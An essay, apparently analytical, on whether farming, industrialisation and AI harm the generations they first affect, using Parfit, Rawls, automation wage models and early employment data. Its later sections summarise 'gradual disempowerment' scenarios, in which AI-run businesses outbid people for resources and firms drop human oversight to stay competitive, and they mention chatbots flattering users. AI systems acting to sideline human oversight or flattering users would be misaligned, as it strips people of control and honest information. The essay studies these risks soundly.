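Smallpox vaccination spread in Britain after about 1800, during the decades when Allen finds no growth in real wages. Davenport thinks it contributed significantly to the rise in urban life expectancy, along with earlier efforts to isolate and inoculate people. A vaccinated child was safer within weeks, whatever the parents earned. Vaccination needed no new factories or houses, and hardly anyone lost a livelihood because of it.

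Saving children's lives may have contributed to slow wage growth by increasing the number of workers. If so, wages alone would be a misleading measure of how people's lives were changing, because a family could gain greatly from a child's survival while its income stayed the same.

Clean water can also help a household almost as soon as it arrives, but towns first have to build reservoirs, pipes and drains. That takes capital, and voters or officials willing to spend it. In Manchester, 200 of every 1,000 babies died before their first birthday in the 1860s, and 211 in the 1890s. Deaths among children aged one to four fell by about a quarter over the same period, but scarlet fever had also become less dangerous. Davenport warns that the effect of sanitary spending on death rates is often hard to detect.

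Vaccination protected people against one of the main causes of early death, and they could benefit without finding a better job or bargaining for higher pay. Cheaper cotton clothes also reached buyers quickly, but clothing was too small a part of their spending to make up for a large loss of income. Most gains from factories reached workers through wages, so those gains depended on how fast capital and population grew, whether new jobs replaced the old ones, and how much power workers had.

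## Whose welfare decides whether a transition was good

British industrialisation destroyed the livelihoods of many handloom weavers and made people born a century later much richer. Historical evidence can establish both facts, but whether the change was good also depends on whose welfare counts and how to weigh one generation's losses against another's gains.

The table uses invented numbers for a society that can either stay as it is or go through a transformative transition. A welfare of 0 means a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Everyone in the table is above 0, so they all have lives worth living.

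| | Without the transition | With the transition |
|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 people at 10 | 100 people at 8 |
| Second generation | 100 people at 10 | 150 people at 7 |
| Third generation | 100 people at 10 | 1,000 people at 30 |
| Total welfare | 3,000 | 31,850 |
| Average per person | 10 | 25.5 |

The first generation loses outright. Over the first two generations together, total welfare is 1,850 with the transition and 2,000 without it.

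### Adding up welfare or averaging it

On the total view, an outcome is better if it contains more welfare summed over everyone who ever lives. The transition is better by 28,850 on this view, entirely because of the third generation. A third generation of only 39 people, each with a welfare level of 30, would be enough to bring the total above 3,000.

The transition is also better by average welfare, because 80% of the people who live with it are in the prosperous third generation. Giving each generation equal weight lowers the average from 25.5 to 15, which is still above 10.

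The two standards conflict when a transition creates many people with poor lives. Suppose the third generation had 1,000 people with a welfare of 1.2 each instead of 30. Total welfare would be 3,050, slightly more than without the transition, but the average would be 2.4 and every generation would be worse off than the one it replaced.

On the total view, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion and discusses it in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017). Early farming raises a milder version of the problem. If farming supported many more people at a slightly lower standard of living, then on the total view it was an improvement even while people were worse off.

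Judging outcomes by average welfare also has an odd implication. If everyone has a welfare level of 10, adding happy people at level 9 makes the outcome worse, even if they harm nobody.

Both standards also allow heavy losses for early generations. In *A Theory of Justice*, the philosopher John Rawls (1999) objected that maximising total welfare could require poor generations to make great sacrifices for much richer ones.

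Giving future welfare less weight would reduce these demands, but it makes the verdict depend on when the gains arrive. If a generation lasts 25 years, a discount rate of 5% a year shrinks the third generation's gain from 29,000 to about 2,500, which is still far more than the first generation's loss of 200. If the same gain arrived after 500 years, a rate of only 2% would shrink it to less than 2, far below the same loss. Rawls regarded this kind of discounting as an ad hoc repair to a mistaken principle.

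### Kant's puzzle and Herzen's complaint

The worry is much older than Rawls. In *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), Immanuel Kant called it "strange" that earlier generations seem to toil only for later ones, and that only the last should live in the building their ancestors worked on. He thought this was puzzling but necessary, because human reason takes many lifetimes to develop and each person dies while the species continues. He added that the ancestors did this work unintentionally, which fits early farmers, who could not have been planning for people thousands of years later.

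According to Rawls, the nineteenth-century Russian socialist Alexander Herzen saw the same pattern as a "chronological unfairness" in human development, since later people profit from their predecessors' labour without making the same sacrifices. In Herzen's *From the Other Shore*, about the failed revolutions of 1848, a character asks whether everyone now alive must be like caryatids, the carved figures that hold up buildings, "supporting a floor for others some day to dance on".

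Isaiah Berlin, writing in The New York Review of Books, took Herzen to be attacking those who excuse certain suffering today by promising millions a later happiness that may never come. The blog post *The Invisible Future* (2025) disputes this reading, because the character who speaks of caryatids also welcomes a revolution in which the innocent will die with the guilty. This character believes that each generation exists for its own sake, but concludes that the old society can perish without regret.

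The argument from uncertainty is a serious objection to adding up welfare. Suppose the transition has only a 1% chance of producing the rich third generation, and otherwise leaves 150 people at 7. Expected total welfare is about 3,190, compared with 3,000 without the transition. On the total view, the transition would be worth making, even though there is a 99% chance that it would leave everyone worse off.

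Rawls thought that Kant's and Herzen's feelings were natural but misplaced. Nobody can change the fact that generations follow one another in time, so that fact is neither just nor unjust. Justice concerns how institutions deal with it. This answers Kant's puzzle well, but it doesn't fully answer Herzen, because people can sometimes choose whether to begin a transition and who will bear its burdens.

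### Which people can complain

People born long after a transition begins usually owe their existence to it. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, argued that a person would never have existed if they had not been conceived within about a month of when they were. A large economic change affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two, nobody alive would have been born without it. Parfit asked how many of us could say that we would have been born if railways and motor cars had never been invented.

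In the example, the 100 people of the first generation exist with or without the transition, so they can complain that it made them worse off. Few of the 150 people in the second generation can make this complaint, because hardly any of them would have existed without the transition. Their welfare is 7, and the welfare of 10 that the transition prevented would have gone to other people.

The same is true of most people in a long loss period. A farmer born a thousand years after farming began may have been less healthy than a forager in the same valley would have been, but that farmer would never have lived as a forager. In the ordinary sense of harm, farming and industrialisation harmed people who were already alive, such as foragers who lost their land and weavers who lost their trade.

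A person-affecting view holds that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for particular people. Going ahead with the transition would be worse for the 100 people in the first generation. Rejecting it would be worse for nobody, because those 100 would be better off and the 1,000 rich people would never exist. On this view the transition is therefore a change for the worse, even though total welfare is more than ten times as high.

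Parfit thought this view had to be wrong. He imagined a woman, Clare, who can either conceive a child now, who will die at 40, or wait two months and conceive a different child, who will live to 80. Conceiving now isn't worse for the first child, who would otherwise never have existed, but most people still think Clare should wait.

Parfit also imagined a community that uses up its resources, lives slightly better for two centuries and leaves people much worse off for many centuries afterwards. The policy is worse for nobody who ever lives, because the later people would not have been born under another policy. Parfit held that this does not weaken the moral objection to the policy. The same objection could apply to refusing a transition, if refusing gave people now slightly better lives but prevented much better lives later.

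Other philosophers give some weight to effects that are worse for nobody, but less than they give to ordinary harm. In the example, even a small weight is enough for the later gains to outweigh the first generation's loss of 200. Total welfare across the second and third generations is 29,050 higher with the transition, and one hundredth of that is about 290.

It doesn't follow that the first generation has a duty to accept the loss. David Boonin, another philosopher, agrees that a policy can make things go much worse without being worse for anyone, but argues that such a policy can't be wrong. Parfit replied that it is wrong to make things go much worse when an alternative would be worse for nobody and have no other moral flaw. That principle applies to Clare if waiting wouldn't make her worse off, but not to the first generation, because the transition does make those people worse off.

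Some philosophers prefer a threshold account of harm. On this account, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, an action can harm people by bringing them into existence below an acceptable level of well-being, even if they would not otherwise have existed. The second generation has a complaint if that level is 7.5, but not if it is 6. It is hard to choose a level that isn't arbitrary. Basic needs such as food are the clearest guide, since going without them damages people in any era.

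### Whether the winners could pay the losers

Economists often ask whether the people who gain from a change could fully compensate those who lose and still be better off. They usually name this test after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A change can pass it even if the losers never receive any compensation.

Suppose people could transfer welfare to one another. Raising the first generation to 10 would take 200 units, and raising the second to 10 would take 450. If the third generation supplied all 650, each member would give up 0.65 and keep 29.35. The transition passes the test easily, but the transfers would have to go back in time. The first generation still has a welfare of 8, so passing the test shows only that the gains are larger than the losses.

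Rawls discusses a stricter rule for public spending, proposed by the economist Knut Wicksell. Anyone who suggests a new project must also propose how to share its cost, and the project goes ahead only if nearly everyone agrees. If the project is worth its cost, some way of sharing the cost should satisfy everyone. Unless its members cared about their descendants, the first generation in the example would reject every plan, because they would have only a loss to share.

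Wicksell's rule assumes that the existing distribution of wealth is fair. It may also fail in practice, because people can hide how much they want a project or use their bargaining power to avoid paying for it.

Compensation is more realistic when winners and losers live at the same time. Suppose a different transition raised 60 people in the first generation from 10 to 15 and lowered the other 40 from 10 to 5. If each winner gave up 3⅓ units, the losers would return to 10 and the winners would still have about 11.7. Factory owners and buyers of cheap cloth gained while many handloom weavers were still alive, so Britain could have compensated the weavers from those gains.

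### What public debt can do for the living

Later generations can't repay people who have died. Rawls points out that economic benefits pass only from earlier generations to later ones. Nobody can now feed a child who went hungry in the Neolithic, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people may still be able to affect some interests of the dead, who may have cared about what happened after their deaths.

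Public debt can bring some of the future gains to people who are still alive. A government borrows, pays those who are losing from the transition, and repays the lenders by taxing a later, richer population. The goods those payments buy still have to come from people who have them today, such as foreign lenders or wealthy citizens. If the money would otherwise have gone into new machines, borrowing it could delay the gains.

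Borrowing helps only if repayment can wait until the gains arrive. If we again treat welfare as goods, suppose the first generation borrows 200 units from abroad at 2% annual interest, enough to raise everyone to 10. After 50 years the debt is about 538 units. If the third generation repays it, each member gives up about 0.54 and keeps more than 29. If the lenders want repayment after 25 years, however, the second generation owes about 328 units, and its members fall from 7 to about 4.8.

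This would have been impossible for early farming because the losses lasted so long. Even at 1% interest, a debt grows about 21,000-fold in a thousand years.

*Intergenerational Exploitation* argues that long-term public debt can allow earlier generations to exploit later ones. Later taxpayers can't agree to the debt in advance. This objection is weaker if the borrowed money compensates people for losses in a transition that makes their descendants rich, but stronger if the descendants inherit the debt without the gains.

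### What Rawls's savings principle would require

Rawls proposed a way to share burdens fairly between generations that can't bargain with one another. In his thought experiment, the original position, people choose principles for their society without knowing their own place in it, including which generation they belong to. They must decide how much each generation should save for the next, counting knowledge and skills as well as machines.

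Someone who maximised their expected welfare would choose the transition. Their expected welfare would be 25.5 if they were equally likely to be any of the 1,250 people who live in the scenario with the transition, and 15 if they were equally likely to belong to each generation. But Rawls requires people to choose terms they could honestly accept even if they turned out to live in a poor generation. He therefore expects them to ask poor generations to save little and richer ones to save more. They find a fair rate by comparing what they would save for their children with what they would feel entitled to expect from their parents.

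The savings should bring about just institutions and secure basic liberties. Once a society has these, justice no longer requires it to become richer, and Rawls thought that great wealth could even be a hindrance. Setting an end point for saving also avoids a problem that Herzen raised. According to NYU DRI's *The Answer*, the French socialist Louis Blanc told Herzen that people must constantly sacrifice themselves for the well-being of society. Herzen replied that society would never attain it if everyone made sacrifices and nobody enjoyed life.

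Whether Rawls's principle permits the transition depends on facts the table leaves out. If people living at 10 already have just institutions, nobody may require them to drop to 8 so that their descendants can live at 30. If they are too poor to maintain such institutions, justice may require some sacrifice.

Even then, the distribution of losses is hard to defend. Compared with life without the transition, the first generation loses 20% and the second loses 30%, whereas Rawls expected every generation except possibly the first to gain from saving.

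Within a generation, Rawls favours the difference principle, which requires a society to make its worst-off group as well off as possible. Applied across generations, the principle would rule out the transition, because the lowest level of welfare is 7 with the transition and 10 without it. It would also rule out most saving by poor societies, so Rawls uses a separate principle between generations. *Just Savings and the Difference Principle* argues that his reasons for requiring saving are also reasons to replace the difference principle with something less egalitarian.

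Rawls also had to explain why people in the original position would agree to save at all. They can't change what earlier generations did, and they would gain nothing themselves from saving. He first assumed that they cared about their descendants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later dropped this assumption and asked which principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed.

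Some harsh transitions may not require trading one generation's welfare for another's. The economist John Maynard Keynes argued that nineteenth-century inequality gave income to people who invested it, much as in Allen's account of Engels' pause. Rawls notes that this defence of inequality can rest entirely on the claim that workers would have been worse off under any other arrangement.

Crafts estimates that British wages would have fallen without industry, which gives some support to this kind of defence, though not for the handloom weavers. In the example, if the first generation would have fallen to 7.5 without the transition, living at 8 would be a gain for them, and the transition could be defended without appealing to their descendants' welfare.

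### When people may have to bear losses for their descendants

A loss is easier to justify if the people who bear it agree to it. Parents often accept hardship for their children, and members of the first generation might willingly live at 8 if they cared enough about later generations.

A vote for a transition doesn't show that everyone agrees to it. Suppose the transition left 51 people in the first generation with welfare of 12 and the other 49 with about 3.8. Average welfare would still be 8, but the 51 who gained could outvote the 49 who lost.

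Berlin's argument about uncertainty supports requiring the consent of those who lose from a transition. People who demand a sacrifice may be wrong about the future, and others will suffer if they are. *The Invisible Future* adds that anyone who can't describe the goal, or how to reach it, has no right to demand the sacrifice. Herzen admitted that he could not say what socialism would look like, and compared the revolutionaries to Columbus, who found a new world without knowing where he was going.

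But requiring everyone's consent would give each living person a veto, which people with unfair privileges could use to block almost any reform. Future people have no vote, and Rawls writes that public decisions about saving are more open to question in their absence, since voters can do irreversible damage to people who can't object. Living people have also benefited from their own ancestors' sacrifices.

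The non-identity problem weakens the case for forcing people to accept losses. If the first generation refuses the transition, the 1,000 people who would have lived at a welfare level of 30 never exist, so the refusal wrongs none of them. The case for forcing the first generation must then rest on how much better the outcome would be, or on a duty to establish just institutions.

A society has better grounds to impose losses to keep its descendants out of hunger and poverty than to raise them from comfort to luxury. Whoever is alive later will need food, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the view that present people can violate the rights of future people by leaving them without such basics.

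Basic needs should also limit what a society can demand from people now. If 20 of the 100 people in the first generation fell from 10 to 0 and the rest stayed at 10, the average would be 8, just as it is when everyone loses 2. Forcing 20 people into destitution is much harder to defend than asking everyone to accept a moderate loss.

Even if every adult in the first generation agreed to the transition, the second generation would have had no say, and lock-in could keep them from reversing it.

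## Which of these mechanisms could operate with AI

David Manheim (2026) argues in *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, that farming and industrialisation harmed most of the people they immediately affected, even though later generations gained. These two transitions are his main evidence for expecting AI to follow the same pattern. He gives odds of 2:1, or about 67%, that people will one day widely agree that AI was clearly net negative for some period.

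### How much two cases can tell us

These odds apply only if superintelligent AI, far more capable than people, exists in 2040. They also assume that transhumanists, who want technology to take people beyond their present limits, agree that the result is at least moderately good.

Manheim's account of history is harsher than the evidence supports. Manheim attributes about ten thousand years of much worse health and shorter lives to farming. But researchers can probably attribute only 1 to 3 cm of lost height in Europe to farming, and nobody has shown that farming shortened lives in general. Industrialisation is also a doubtful example of harm, because British wages might have been lower without it.

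To look beyond farming and industrialisation, Manheim asked ChatGPT to name the five largest technological transformations, and then asked whether each had plausibly been bad for most people at first. The answers added writing, metalworking, and electricity combined with computing. Manheim admits that the second question was leading; an earlier, more neutral version had produced a list of benefits.

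The post also gives vaccines, modern sanitation and infection control as counterexamples, because they helped people from the start. Manheim's explanation is that some technologies improve life directly, while those that change production or coordination tend to benefit the already powerful most.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a simple rule for estimating a probability from very few cases:

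probability of harm = (harmful cases + 1) / (all cases + 2)

If farming and industrialisation both count as harmful, the rule gives 3/4, or 75%. If only farming counts as harmful, the rule gives 50%. If both count as harmful but the three health technologies belong in the same group as AI, it gives 3/7, or 43%. The result depends heavily on which cases we think resemble AI. Manheim acknowledges this problem and adds that the arrival of a more intelligent species might be a better comparison than any earlier technology.

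Counting cases therefore can't settle much. We learn more by asking what caused the past losses and what would have to be true for AI to cause similar ones.

### What "normal technology" means

Manheim's title refers to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and object to treating it as a separate species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that AI helps or harms people when someone deploys it, not when a company develops it. Companies first have to turn models into products. Users then have to learn to work with those products, and organisations and laws often have to change. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to be slow even if AI's capabilities improve quickly.

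Narayanan and Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology", think it can still be harmful and unpredictable. They point out that the spread of AI companions surprised most observers, as did some of the harm from chatbots that flatter their users. They also expect work to change a great deal. In slides on their essay, Narayanan compares the change to the industrial revolution and predicts that most future tasks will involve telling AI what to do and keeping it under control.

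Manheim accepts the comparison with earlier technologies but doesn't find it reassuring, because a normal technology destroyed the livelihoods of the handloom weavers. *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025), from the US think tank ITIF, draws the opposite lesson, arguing that the great advances of the last two hundred years did not cause widespread job losses or instability. But that period starts in 1825, when the weavers' pay had already collapsed.

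AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin to improve itself within 2 to 10 years and become capable enough to overcome the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of these limits lie in institutions and organisations, so better-designed AI can't remove them.

### A race between automation and capital

According to Allen, British wages lagged during Engels' pause because the new technology needed more capital than the country had. With AI, the supply of capital could again lag behind what the technology needs. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task people can.

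One economic model divides all work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine would need to do them. Machines can do every task below a certain level, and this level rises over time. The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one is of little use without more of the others. If machines are plentiful, the tasks that only people can do limit production, so workers can earn a lot. But automation also crowds workers into a shrinking set of tasks.

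With the values Korinek and Suh chose, their model reduces to

output = 0.5 / (m²/K + (1 − m)²)

wage = 0.5(1 − m)² / (m²/K + (1 − m)²)²

where m is the share of tasks that machines can do and K is the amount of capital per worker. Once m passes K/(K + 1), there are too many workers for the tasks that only people can do. Some have to compete directly with machines, and the wage stays at 0.5, which is also what a unit of capital earns.

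The model starts with 61% of tasks automated and 4.6 units of capital. The table shows output and wages at higher levels of automation, with that amount of capital and with twice as much.

| Tasks machines can do | Output, capital 4.6 | Wage, capital 4.6 | Output, capital 9.2 | Wage, capital 9.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 2.14 | 1.40 | 2.58 | 2.04 |
| 70% | 2.54 | 1.17 | 3.49 | 2.19 |
| 80% | 2.79 | 0.62 | 4.56 | 1.67 |
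| 90% | 2.80 | 0.50 | 5.10 | 0.52 |
| 100% | 2.80 | 0.50 | 5.10 | 0.50 |

If automation rises from 61% to 80% and capital doesn't grow, wages fall by more than half while output rises by about 30%. If capital doubles instead, wages rise by about 19%, from 1.40 to 1.67. But when machines can do everything, extra capital no longer raises wages.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

- In "business as usual", the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year, and wages and output both rise by roughly 2% a year.
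- In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do everything within 20 years. Wages rise slightly at first and then collapse before automation is complete.
- In the aggressive AGI scenario, full automation takes five years and wages collapse after about three.
- In the "bout of automation", machines quickly take over many tasks but a long tail of difficult ones remains. Wages collapse, then begin to recover around the ninth year, once enough capital has built up.

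The last scenario is the closest to Engels' pause, because workers eventually share in the gains. It requires that machines remain unable to do some tasks for a long time. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) says the key difference between the scenarios is how difficulty is distributed across tasks. If difficult tasks never run out, wages in the model keep rising as long as the share of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 18% a year, the rate at which capital can grow in the long run. People could also choose to keep some jobs for humans, such as priests and judges, whom Korinek and Suh mention.

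Economists disagree about which side of the peak we are on. With capital held at its starting level, wages in Korinek and Suh's model peak when about 58% of tasks are automated, so further automation would already lower them. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) uses a different model and estimates that further automation would raise average wages, even as workers' share of income fell. It adds that inequality could still grow and wages could fall in some sectors.

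### If physical work is harder to automate

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) separate tasks that someone could do remotely from physical tasks that require a person to be present, such as surgery, classroom teaching and manual labour. They assume that AI can take over all the remote tasks while robots improve much more slowly. In their main model, the two kinds of work complement each other, just as a recipe is of little use without a cook.

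As AI takes over remote tasks, people move into physical jobs. They become more productive there, because they have better plans, designs and advice to work with. But they also compete with one another for those jobs. With Kording and Marinescu's main assumptions, wages are proportional to

(output / share of workers in physical jobs)^1.67

Suppose the share of workers in physical jobs rises from 30% to 33%, an increase of one tenth. If output grows by 15%, wages rise by about 8%. If it grows by only 6%, wages fall by about 6%.

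In the main simulation, wages rise and then fall as automation advances, which would resemble the handloom weavers' boom and collapse. Marinescu suggests that wage growth may slow once AI has automated about a third of cognitive tasks, according to Penn SP2's *The AI pay boost could peak sooner than you think, professor says*.

However, Kording says in *Intelligence saturation* that this path isn't a prediction. Kording and Marinescu chose two of the model's values to illustrate wages rising and then falling. When they gave physical work a larger weight in the economy, 0.35 instead of 0.20, wages rose throughout.

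The main simulation also keeps the amount of AI fixed while AI takes over more tasks. When Kording and Marinescu let the stock of AI double every six months, wages rose and then levelled off. Wages also rose, but more slowly, when it doubled every two years. A temporary fall in wages returned at the slower rate if people could easily replace physical goods and services with virtual ones, as students might by leaving classrooms for AI tutors.

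The worst outcome for workers can therefore happen only if AI replaces people faster than it makes the remaining workers more productive, and there is too little other work that machines can't do. If robots also became cheap and capable, physical jobs would offer much less protection.

### Workers that companies can copy

After people took up farming, population growth absorbed much of the extra food. Something similar could happen faster with AI, because training a human expert takes years, while a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) cites the economist Robin Hanson on the advantages of such workers. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagines an economy of copied human minds, most of which earn little more than it costs to run them.

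Suppose an AI system can do an accountant's work as well as a person can, and one copy costs $20,000 a year to run. Firms will add copies as long as each one earns them more than that. Competition then pushes the price of a year's work down to $20,000, and a human accountant can't charge more for the same service. If running costs halve every two years, the price falls to $5,000 after four years and $625 after ten, while the accountant's food and rent may not get any cheaper.

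Human populations grow slowly, so a gain leaves people better off for a while. In the earlier farming example, the first gain lasted 137 years because the population took that long to quadruple. A stock of AI that doubles every six months quadruples in a year.

AI also differs from farming in a way that favours people. In the farming example, average income eventually fell below its original level, so no way of dividing the food could have given everyone as much as before. AI systems use electricity and chips rather than food, and the number of people needn't rise. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18% a year even though wages have collapsed. That output would be more than enough to compensate every worker, so whether people lost out would depend on who received it.

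Cheap copies of AI also raise wages where AI complements human work, as it does for physical workers in Kording and Marinescu's model, although each additional copy raises them by less than the one before.

### Who owns computing power and land

In the last row of the table above, where capital has doubled, a worker and a unit of capital each earn 0.50. Someone with the average holding of 9.2 units receives 5.10, more than double the starting average income of 2.14. Someone who owns nothing receives 0.50, down nearly two-thirds from 1.40. To avoid a loss, that person would need about 1.8 units of capital, a fifth of the average holding.

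Computing power is one kind of capital that could make its owners rich. Korinek and Suh expect it to earn very high returns while it is scarce. But companies can build more chips and data centres, so computing power may eventually earn no more than other capital. Korinek and Suh warn that this adjustment could take a long time.

The supply of land is fixed, and minerals are limited too. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource whose owners always receive 10% of output, wages peak after about ten years instead of rising indefinitely, even in their business-as-usual scenario, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarce. If output grows tenfold, the owners' income does too, and someone whose wage stayed the same could then rent only a tenth as much land as before.

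Kulveit and colleagues describe an extreme version in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. People could then be unable to afford food and housing, even in a very rich economy where digital entertainment is almost free.

This resembles early farming, where a landless worker's income could fall as the good land filled up. In most farming regions, though, inequality in house sizes took more than a thousand years to rise clearly. The delay could be far shorter with AI, because companies already own the data centres. Households would be much safer if most of them owned some of this capital, or if governments owned part of it and shared the income.

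### When governments and firms need people less

Governments can share income only if those in power want them to, and AI could weaken ordinary people's influence over that choice. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because these systems depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, and workers can strike.

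If AI did most of this work, people could still vote but would have less bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which are funded by oil or other resources and depend less on taxing their citizens. A government funded by AI profits might have little financial reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. AI surveillance could also make protest harder.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that no part of society could easily correct the others. For example, if the government supported everyone who had lost their work, citizens would depend on the government just as it stopped depending on them. Companies could also use their profits to influence laws and public opinion.

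Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. People might stay rich while losing influence over the economy and politics, or they might become unable to meet their basic needs. The first would not count as a loss period if judged by income alone, even though people would have less say over how they lived.

History partly supports this argument. Cheap iron weapons may have helped ordinary farmers bargain, and British workers had little power before they could vote. But rulers' need for labour did not always protect workers, since some early states used force to keep them. A government that didn't need workers would have less reason to force them to work, but also less reason to keep them healthy and fed.

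The comparison with oil states also has limits. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so existing institutions may matter more than the source of a government's revenue. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI through their jobs, which would preserve some of workers' bargaining power.

*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. The objection is reasonable, because mass unemployment or political conflict could cut off the investment and public support that AI companies need. But such a crisis would also hurt the people living through it, and might not restore the influence they had lost.

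Competition could make AI hard to give up. According to Kulveit and colleagues, firms that keep close human oversight may lose business to firms that don't, and governments may fear falling behind their rivals. Similarly, two neighbouring groups might both take up farming although both would prefer to keep foraging. People may also stop learning skills they expect machines to take over, as early farmers' children lost much of their parents' knowledge of hunting.

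### Effects on jobs so far

The clearest sign of harm is among young workers in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026, and found no widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample had grown by about 6% since November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and by about 4% in the 20% of occupations most exposed to AI.

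Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

Employers mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI mostly assists workers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, whereas many handloom weavers lost their trade in mid-career.

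Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller one. But it remains when they leave out technology firms, and it kept growing long after interest rates peaked.

Researchers have found a similar pattern in some other countries, but not all. Stanford's SIEPR notes comparable effects on the hiring of young people in Britain. DG Trésor, the French treasury, reports that the first redundancies attributable to AI have been mainly in finance and IT, which are among the most exposed industries. Mehdi and Frenette's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew whether or not jobs were exposed to AI. It adds that some of the trends began before AI was widely available. It is unclear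 whether AI caused the more recent ones or whether they had other causes, such as adjustment after the pandemic, rapid population changes or trade tensions with the United States.

Most firms are still at an early stage with AI. Genre and Parpais (2026) report that 67% of French firms with at least 20 employees use generative AI, but only 31% of these users, or about a fifth of all the firms, have seen productivity gains. Genre and Parpais also report that firms expect larger productivity gains and a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

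By contrast, a euro-area survey analysed by the Banque de France (2026) found that manufacturing and service firms that used AI more heavily tended to expect faster employment growth. This doesn't prove that AI creates jobs, because growing firms may be more willing to invest in it. According to DG Trésor, researchers can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' use of it is still modest.

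### An early gain in health

AI has no close counterpart to the waste, crowding and livestock that made many early farmers ill. Manheim worries more about AI helping someone create a biological weapon, which could cause enormous harm even during a short transition.

AI has already brought some health benefits. Gommers and colleagues compared breast cancer screening with and without AI support in a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, published in January 2026. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists worked without it, and false alarms were no more common.

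In a trial of AI in cancer screening, cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference could be due to chance. The trial also hasn't shown that fewer women die when AI is used. Still, patients can benefit from an earlier diagnosis whatever their wealth or income, as people in industrial Britain could from smallpox vaccination.

### Why early signs settle little

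Many of the harms of earlier transitions came late. The first signs of animal-borne disease in human DNA date from at least 4,000 years after farming began in southwest Asia. Handloom weavers prospered around 1800, before their pay collapsed, so a survey of weavers at that time would have found that machines were good for them.

Stable employment is therefore weak evidence that AI won't harm workers later. Suppose employment would look stable at this stage in 90% of transitions that never harm typical workers, and in 75% of those that harm them later. Someone who initially thought the two kinds equally likely should raise their estimate of the chance of avoiding later harm from 50% to only about 55%.

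Early losses are also weak evidence of lasting harm. Young people who can't find a first job in an exposed occupation may find other work, or employers may start hiring again once they learn what AI can't do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't predict whether the gap will continue.

One of the more informative things to measure is the share of workers in physical jobs. In Kording and Marinescu's model, automation can lower wages only if this share rises. They cite research implying that it has changed little or even fallen, partly because firms that don't use AI have grown more slowly. If so, automation should currently be raising average wages. A rapid move into physical jobs without a matching rise in output would be a much stronger warning, but in the model wages would already be falling by then.

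## How the path changes what living people gain or lose

Many handloom weavers were too old to benefit when British wages rose, but a child in the same town could have lived through the same years and gained overall. Whether a transition is good for someone depends partly on how long the losses last compared with the years that person has left.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose someone has 40 years left, each with a quality of 1. A transition kills them at once with probability p. Otherwise they live for T years at a quality of 0.8 and for the rest of their 40 years at a quality of 2. If they care only about the average number of years weighted by quality, they break even when

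(1 − p) × (0.8T + 2(40 − T)) = 40

With a loss period of 10 years, surviving is worth 8 + 60 = 68, so they break even at a 41% risk of death. With a loss period of 30 years, surviving is worth 44, and the break-even risk falls to 9%. If the loss period exceeds 33 years and four months, they lose even if the transition carries no risk of death.

The table shows the break-even risk for people with different numbers of years left.

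| Loss period | 15 years left | 40 years left | 60 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 38% | 46% | 47% |
| 10 years | 17% | 41% | 44% |
| 20 years | always lose | 29% | 38% |
| 30 years | always lose | 9% | 29% |

With these values, a person loses overall if the loss period lasts more than five-sixths of their remaining years. A loss period of 30 years, about as long as wages stagnated in Allen's figures for Britain, would leave everyone with less than 36 years to live worse off overall. A loss period as long as the one some scholars attribute to farming would do the same to everyone alive when it began.

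### Children, longer lives and attitudes to risk

The calculation counts only one person's years. If the disaster would also kill their children, that person might think it twice as bad as losing their own 40 years. With a 10-year loss period, the break-even risk would then fall from 41% to 26%.

It also treats a gamble as no worse than a certainty with the same average, but many people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. If the value of a life grew only with the square root of its quality-weighted years, the 41% figure would fall to 23%.

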